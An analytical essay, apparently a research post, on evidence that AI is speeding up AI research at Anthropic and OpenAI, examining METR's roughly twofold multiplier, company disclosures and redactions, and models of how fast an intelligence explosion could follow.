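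METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, which are meant to show a change before it reaches finished models, implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The criticism is fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is meaningful only if the measurement is accurate to within 1.5%, and no measure of AI progress is nearly that accurate. On AECI, a different measure, that difference would be less than half a point a year, while METR's confidence interval for the later trend was about 20 points wide.

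In its November review, METR agreed that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. Anthropic's conclusion in August was therefore defensible, but its public wording hid how close the decision was.

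The August decision looks even closer because an expected doubling would have been enough. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, so it would have needed to expect only a slight further rise. It could reasonably have expected no rise if it believed its estimate was too high. But it published neither the estimate nor its forecast, so readers in August had no reason to ask about either.

Sixteen weeks passed between July 15 and METR's review. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its earlier pace, it made about as much progress in those weeks as it would previously have made in seven months.

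### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

Anthropic has strong financial reasons to claim that its research is accelerating. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, and reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. According to Rijo, Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Few investors would want to fund that if they expected slow progress. A reputation for speed probably also helps Anthropic recruit researchers, who want to work with the best tools.

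Anthropic's published estimates of overall progress for August and the autumn were at or below METR's outside estimate of about twice the earlier pace, which is not what we would expect if Anthropic were inflating them to attract investors. This comparison can't detect inflated benchmark scores, however, because METR's estimate used Anthropic's own scores and would be inflated too. Anthropic also warned that the true gains were smaller than its staff's fourfold productivity estimate and its eightfold rise in code output suggested. Exaggeration is easier to find in executives' spoken remarks, such as Amodei's claim that his prediction of 90% AI-written code had come true at Anthropic.

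Anthropic also disclosed its most important claim, the November 10 determination, among the risks it described to investors, which would be an odd place to advertise. Zinner found no announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. US securities law can make a company liable for leaving something important out of its disclosures to investors, so companies list many risks that never happen. Such caution could explain the wording "may imminently meet". "Have met" is harder to explain as caution, because a company can also be liable for a false statement.

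METR's work may have influenced the change. METR finished its assessment on October 29 and published it on November 5, after Anthropic had checked it for confidential information. Anthropic therefore probably knew METR's conclusions when it filed the first amendment on November 2. It would have been hard for Anthropic to tell investors that the threshold was far off days before METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

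Anthropic also had reasons to stay below the threshold, since crossing it brings new duties and may alarm regulators and the public. The August wording, the framing of the February survey, and the April decision to apply the threshold to capabilities instead of researchers' productivity all fit this motive. These choices don't show that Anthropic intended to avoid the threshold, because each also has an innocent explanation.

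The duties are fairly light, though, and on November 10 Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. It also declared the threshold met based on what it expected, although its newest model had not met it. A company determined to stay below the threshold could have waited until it observed a doubling. On balance, the record supports the view that Anthropic understated its position in the summer more than the view that it exaggerated in the autumn, but the evidence for either is weak.

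Developers could also have a political motive to claim that progress is fast. On September 12, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Days earlier, Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. People who want such rules have a reason to stress how fast AI is advancing, whether or not they also want to impress investors. Both motives would lead to larger claims, so outsiders can't tell from the claims alone which motive is behind them.

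### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's announcement that it had an automated research intern raises a different problem. In October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly set a deadline of September 2026 for reaching that goal, according to eWeek. OpenAI announced success in the month of the deadline, based on its own measurements.

In March, OpenAI's goal was already a system for tasks that would take a person a few days, according to a summary of Heaven's (2026) MIT Technology Review article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. OpenAI therefore did not invent an easy definition at the last moment. The summary calls the system an "autonomous AI research intern", whereas OpenAI wrote in September of "well-defined research tasks under human direction". But this may not be a lower standard, since an intern normally works under direction.

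OpenAI's definition also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed. If the system completed one three-day task in five and a researcher had to intervene in the other four, OpenAI could still truthfully report that it can carry out tasks of a few days, although most researchers would not want to rely on it. OpenAI's figure for how often people had to intervene covers work of four to eight hours, so it doesn't measure how well the system handles work that takes several days.

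OpenAI published more evidence on daily use than on this central claim. It reported rising agent use, more experiments and fewer requests for technical help, and was fairly candid about the limits of its data. Its usage figures cover most but not all of its researchers' agents, and it left out groups of results with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. It called the measurements preliminary and expected overall progress to speed up less than one might infer from them. The data make a large increase in AI use very credible, but they don't show that OpenAI has passed a particular standard, because it never defined one.

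OpenAI also gave no progress multiplier. It reported that the data were consistent with many employees' impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating" research, a phrase that could describe a speedup of 1.2 or 3. OpenAI's safety policy has no level for research interns, so the announcement did not by itself trigger any new protections. OpenAI could therefore claim success without taking on the obligations that Anthropic would face if it crossed its threshold.

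An outside evaluator could have tested the claim by choosing a set of multi-day tasks in advance and publishing how often the system succeeded. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took part in a pilot assessment of a related question, the risk from AI agents used inside their companies.

### Outside access and redactions

METR's reviews of Anthropic in 2026 had different terms. For a relatively light one in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read only the company's internal risk report. They published their conclusions in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

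| METR's work | What METR saw | Anthropic's rights | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report, May | A non-public supplement and answers to questions | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Review of the August section on misalignment, October | The internal risk report | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal data, forecasts and staff interviews | Redaction | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

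The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic removed nothing from the May and October reviews, but METR also had much less to reveal in them. The November work had the most redactions and still told the public more. Without it, nobody outside Anthropic would have known that the company's private estimate for August was so close to 2. METR also lists the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust. A veto is more worrying than a redaction, because if a company blocks a critical review, the public may never learn that the review existed. Anthropic did at least let METR disclose from the start that it was reviewing the February report.

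Anthropic's reason for the November redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. OpenAI has promised to keep reporting on its progress, subject to security and the protection of proprietary information. These are good reasons to withhold training methods, and probably some details of compute and algorithmic progress, but they are less convincing for a single summary figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, yet it let METR publish both the 1.97 figure and the private remark about exceeding 2. It evidently did not think in November that either would help competitors much, so concern about helping them doesn't explain why the August report left both out.

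The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects most of Anthropic's board, can request an outside review of a risk report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not requested one for the August report, and thought that it should next time. In November Mowshowitz supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could give legislators the evidence without giving it to competitors.

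Anthropic's November 10 claim is the hardest to check. The company hasn't specified which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, so no later result could clearly prove the claim wrong. But METR has seen some of Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. If Anthropic agreed, then once that model is finished METR could report whether the forecasts were accurate, without revealing how Anthropic built it.

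## What a multiplier of two implies about takeoff

Even an exact multiplier measures only the speed of progress at one moment, and takeoff depends on whether that speed keeps rising. If AI doubles the pace once and has no further effect, ten years of progress take five years. If the multiplier starts at 2 and doubles every six months, the same progress takes about a year and a half.

The table compares these cases in baseline years, where one baseline year is the amount of progress that would be made in a year without AI. The numbers are only illustrative.

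| Multiplier | Baseline years in year 1 | In year 2 | In year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Starts at 2, doubles every six months | 4.3 | 17 | 69 |

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has a model of AI improving its own software on a fixed stock of chips. One parameter is how much faster software progress becomes when AI first automates the research. A separate parameter determines whether the pace then rises or falls.

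A constant multiplier can still bring a milestone forward a lot if the milestone is already close. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the recent pace of progress with no further acceleration, and still found that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive by the end of 2027. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) argues that even a one-time doubling could lead to superhuman AI as early as 2028 or 2029, and that 2027 becomes more plausible if multipliers of 4 and 8 follow.

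Growth in the multiplier matters much more after AI surpasses human researchers. The AI 2027 forecast estimated that going from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one would take 19 years of human-only research. At a constant software progress multiplier of 2, that step would take nine and a half years. The forecast's median was under four months because its projected multiplier was already 25 at the start of the step and rising.

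### Cotra's argument

In November 2026, Cotra made the best-known case that doubling the pace of AI research progress leads quickly to takeoff. She first worked out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be, then extrapolated the pace of progress.

Cotra reasons that doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. Because she treats labour and experiment compute as equally important, this implies a researcher uplift of 4 to 9, or about 10 once the easier ideas are used up.

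Before AI helped much, growth in staff and compute made up for ideas getting harder to find. The human workforce still grows at about its old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to sustain a faster pace. Cotra considers values well above or below 10 plausible, but she doubts that any number of new hires could have given Anthropic the same speedup.

Suppose a lab's staff and experiment compute have each been doubling every year. To keep algorithmic progress at twice its old pace, the lab's combined research input has to quadruple every year instead of doubling. Compute still only doubles, so under Cotra's assumption that labour and compute are equally important, effective labour has to grow eightfold. Hiring supplies a factor of 2, and AI uplift has to supply the remaining factor of 4. At this lab, an uplift that rose from 10 to 40 in a year would only keep the multiplier at 2.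 The uplift reported by Anthropic's staff tripled in about half a year, which would be fast enough to raise the multiplier if their answers were accurate.

Häggström (2026), in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, quotes Cotra's extrapolation. In her account, about a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest acceleration to a doubling. At the doubled pace, another year's worth takes six months, and the pace doubles again. The next doubling takes three months and the one after that six weeks. The steps add up to one year:

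1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1

In theory, capabilities would become infinite at that point. Cotra expects progress to reach a ceiling on software efficiency first, but she thinks the ceiling is very far away, so she concludes that AI would reach "extreme superintelligence within a year". She calls the extrapolation naive and says it assumes that AI is nearly doubling the pace of progress and that the acceleration is smooth. As Häggström notes, it isn't clear whether a more realistic model would give an earlier or a later date.

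The result is sensitive to how much progress the first doubling took. Cotra counts it as one baseline year. But if Anthropic's models improved at about twice their old pace throughout the year to October 2026, as METR's slope suggests, the company made two baseline years of progress in that time. The next doubling would then take a year, the one after that six months, and the whole series two years. (Both totals treat the multiplier as constant until each doubling is complete. If it rises continuously, they shrink to about 9 and 17 months.)

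Smoothness also doesn't determine the shape of the curve. A rise from 1 to 2 is both a doubling and an increase of 1, so it can't show which pattern will continue. If each baseline year of progress adds another 1, the multiplier goes from 2 to 3 to 4, rather than from 2 to 4 to 8. It then doubles about every eight months, and progress never becomes infinite. The first calendar year would bring 3.4 baseline years of progress and the second 9.3. That is still extremely fast, but it would leave much more time to respond than if the multiplier doubled with each baseline year.

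People who accept METR's measurement still disagree about what comes next. Buck Shlegeris, the chief executive of Redwood Research, puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, which is lower than Lifland and colleagues' estimate. He worries that some people are treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default, and he notes that small differences in the rate of acceleration can move the dates a lot.

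### Returns to research effort

Whether AI can keep accelerating its own development on the same chips depends on *r*, the parameter from the dispute over AI 2027. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once.

Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling software efficiency also doubles the amount of research AI can do each month. If *r* is 1, each doubling of efficiency requires twice as much new effort as the last, but AI supplies effort twice as fast, so every doubling takes the same time. If *r* is 2, cumulative effort has to grow by only 41% for each doubling, so each doubling requires 41% more new effort than the last. AI still supplies effort twice as fast, so each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. If *r* is below 1, the required effort grows faster than the supply, and progress slows.

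In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before. The table shows what this implies if the first doubling takes six months.

| *r* | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8.1 months | 10.9 | 14.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.2 (Davidson, by 2025) | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.2 |
| 1.6 (Kwa's example) | 4.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 (implied by AI 2027) | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

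Forethought estimated *r* by comparing how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort grows, measured roughly by the number of human researchers. It found that software probably improves faster, which suggests that *r* is above 1. If so, the first AI systems that could fully automate AI research might produce much better ones within months, even on the same chips.

The estimate is uncertain because both growth rates are uncertain. For example, Epoch AI's best guess is that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, or 3.3 doublings, with an 80% interval from 1 to 5.6 doublings. If staff and experiment compute had both doubled each year, one doubling of all research inputs would have produced 3.3 doublings of efficiency. But if the number of chips is fixed, only labour grows. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55, *r* would be about 1.8, and the interval would run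 from 0.55 to 3.1. Progress would slow down at the lower end and take off very quickly at the upper end.

Kwa used an *r* of 1.6 in early 2026 to argue that takeoff might already have begun. According to him, this value was well within the error bars of three of Epoch AI's four methods, though he called the estimates highly uncertain. He entered it into a Forethought calculator with a starting multiplier of 2. The result was that an AI company's software engineering labour, counting AI's work as the equivalent number of people, would grow almost a thousandfold in 12 months and a millionfold in 19. (Kwa described an *r* of 1.6 as making each doubling 1.6 times faster than the last. In the simple model above, it would be 1.3 times faster.)

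Kwa equates a millionfold increase with six years of progress at the pace of 2020 to 2024, or tenfold a year. The first thousandfold increase would then be three years of progress in one year, and the second would be three years of progress in seven months, so the average multiplier would be about 3 in the first period and 5 in the second. This is much slower than Cotra's extrapolation, although both start at a multiplier of 2.

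Kwa did not think this scenario was the most likely. Both parameters were at the high end of what he considered likely, and his median for the multiplier at the time was below 2. One reader objected that the calculator assumes AI has already automated all AI research. Kwa replied that the underlying model is general enough to apply before that point.

The reader's objection affects how to interpret METR's result. Before full automation, the multiplier can rise because AI learns to do more of the research, whatever the value of *r*. Even if *r* were 0.7, AI could still raise the multiplier to 2 and well beyond as it took over more tasks. Progress would start to slow only once few tasks were left. A rise to 2 is therefore evidence that AI is automating research, but weak evidence that the feedback loop will sustain itself afterwards.

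### Experiment compute as a ceiling

O'Shei (2026) replies to Cotra with a more direct objection in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, arguing that a shortage of chips will stop the multiplier from rising much further. Faster engineers can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but they still need time on a cluster to test the idea.

Some people who have done this research at leading companies agree that compute would be the main constraint. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five of them, apparently the same March 2024 answers that Kokotajlo and Lifland used in AI 2027. The imagined company has 30 copies of each employee working 30 times as fast, which gives it 900 times as much cognitive labour, while its compute keeps growing at the usual rate.

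The researchers estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast, and stressed how uncertain they were. Most thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main limit. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for chips, so more labour would not produce an enormous speedup.

The researchers disagreed about how much more an AI could learn from experiments on the same chips. Abundant AI labour could catch subtle bugs, stop unpromising runs early and monitor every experiment. One researcher suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, and that AI might pick more of them. Another thought that many people already choose experiments well, and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could choose. Small experiments would probably gain most, since most of the work in them is writing code. But some methods, perhaps including training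 on human feedback, work only at large scale.

Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks are a small and biased sample, and Forethought thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. But the low answer, that full automation would only double the pace of progress, can now be tested. If it is right, Anthropic has almost reached the limit, although in August it classified none of its research work as fully autonomous. Either the limit is higher than 2, or AI has already provided most of the speedup it ever will on these chips.

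Whether there is a limit depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, between labour and experiment compute. The CES formula used earlier to reproduce Anthropic's figure of 40 corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.56. For other elasticities, the exponents −0.8 and −1.25 become *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ* and 1/*ρ*, respectively.

If *σ* is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as uplift rises, so the software progress multiplier cannot exceed 0.45^(1/*ρ*). For example, *σ* = 0.5 gives *ρ* = −1 and a ceiling of 1/0.45, or about 2.2. The table converts the results to overall progress multipliers, assuming that algorithms supply two thirds of progress.

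| Elasticity *σ* | Uplift of 4 | Uplift of 10 | Uplift of 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.47 | 1.65 | 1.80 | 1.81 |
| 0.7 | 1.62 | 2.12 | 3.31 | 4.6 |
| 0.8 | 1.68 | 2.34 | 4.73 | 17 |
| 1 | 1.76 | 2.70 | 8.73 | None |

No existing measurement can easily distinguish the last four rows at an uplift of 4, even though their ceilings range from 1.81 to infinity. Current multipliers are therefore weak evidence of how far the multiplier can rise.

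METR's result does count against very strong complements. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, the overall multiplier is 1.67, which is impossible at *σ* = 0.2. At *σ* = 0.5 it is possible, but only with an uplift of 11, close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported, and even infinitely fast researchers could then raise the multiplier only to 1.81. At *σ* = 1, an uplift of 3.5 is enough and the multiplier has no upper limit.

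The staff's high estimate of their own speed could equally mean that takeoff is imminent, as many people think, or that chips are holding research back. Cotra's explanation is that the easy ideas are running out, so researchers need a large uplift just to sustain a doubling. The staff may also have overstated their uplift.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated the elasticity in a 2025 paper, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their answer depended on how they measured compute. When they used total research compute, labour and compute were substitutes, and there would be no ceiling. When they used the number of experiments a lab could run at the scale of its best models, labour and compute were complements, and the ceiling would be low. Which result is right therefore depends largely on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments,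 and the interviewed researchers also disagreed about this.

The simplest reply to the argument for a ceiling is that an AI with better judgment about experiments would raise the ceiling as well as speed up labour. If it learns twice as much from each run, the effect is like having twice as many chips, so the ceiling doubles. The formula can't represent this because it treats all of AI's help as faster work. But AI still does relatively badly on tasks that need judgment, so this reply depends more on future systems than on current ones.

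The supply of chips will also grow. One of the interviewed researchers expected companies to use abundant AI labour to acquire more compute. In a separate analysis, Forethought gives about an 80% chance that the feedback loop in which AI helps produce more chips could sustain accelerating progress by itself. But building factories and data centres takes much longer than improving software, so this loop makes a lasting acceleration more likely, but not Cotra's one-year timetable.

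Finally, METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is probably the best evidence against a low ceiling, since METR saw internal data on compute. But Anthropic redacted the analysis, and a bottleneck might not be obvious until research reaches it.

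### Whether the warning comes early or late

Takeoff starts when AI has roughly human-level research ability, and by that definition a multiplier of 2 is an early sign of takeoff. Anthropic's AI was not yet doing any of its research fully autonomously when METR measured the doubling. AI 2027 likewise forecast a software progress multiplier of 5 at the start of takeoff, while doubling overall progress requires a software multiplier of only about 2.5.

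But a multiplier is a late sign that AI has begun to accelerate research. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reviewed the evidence in spring 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of the company's benchmark trend. Todd thought the most plausible explanation was a fluke or an unusually large training run. He estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of about 1.2 and concluded that it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. That was reasonable at the time, but within about six months METR had measured a multiplier of two.

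Part of the delay arises because observers have to measure progress over many months, and if the multiplier is rising, its average over that period is lower than its current value. Suppose the multiplier doubles every six months and an evaluator reports its average over the past year. When the average reaches 2, the true multiplier is already 3.7, and it passed 2 more than five months earlier. METR's slope covers a similar period, so if Anthropic's pace was rising during the year, it was above the reported 1.9 by the end.

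Some other indicators could move sooner. Todd suggests watching the price of computing power, which should rise as AI workers become more valuable. It had usually fallen by about 30% a year, but it rose by 30% in the four months before he wrote. The price doesn't depend on what AI companies say about themselves, though it also rises when ordinary customers use more AI.

Staff surveys can show growth earlier too, even if their absolute figures are too high. AI Futures Project calculated that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months, based on Anthropic's surveys and a correction for Mythos Preview being above trend. That growth rate is roughly right if employees always exaggerate by the same proportion, but too high if they exaggerate more as they hand AI longer projects, which seems quite possible.

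Only repeated measurements can show how fast the multiplier is growing, and even a second one can change a forecast a lot. Lifland and colleagues' forecast moved later when they added a multiplier for May 2026 to the one for November, because the two values together implied slower growth than most of the remaining simulations.

Repeating METR's assessment in spring 2027 could distinguish some of the possibilities. After six months, the pace would still be 2 if the speedup was a one-time gain, about 3.3 if each baseline year adds 1, and 4 on Cotra's extrapolation. METR would not have been surprised if the true value behind its estimate of 2 was anywhere from 1.3 to 3. A repeat with errors that large could probably distinguish 4 from 2, but not from 3.3. If the pace were 4, extreme superintelligence would be only about six months away on Cotra's timetable.
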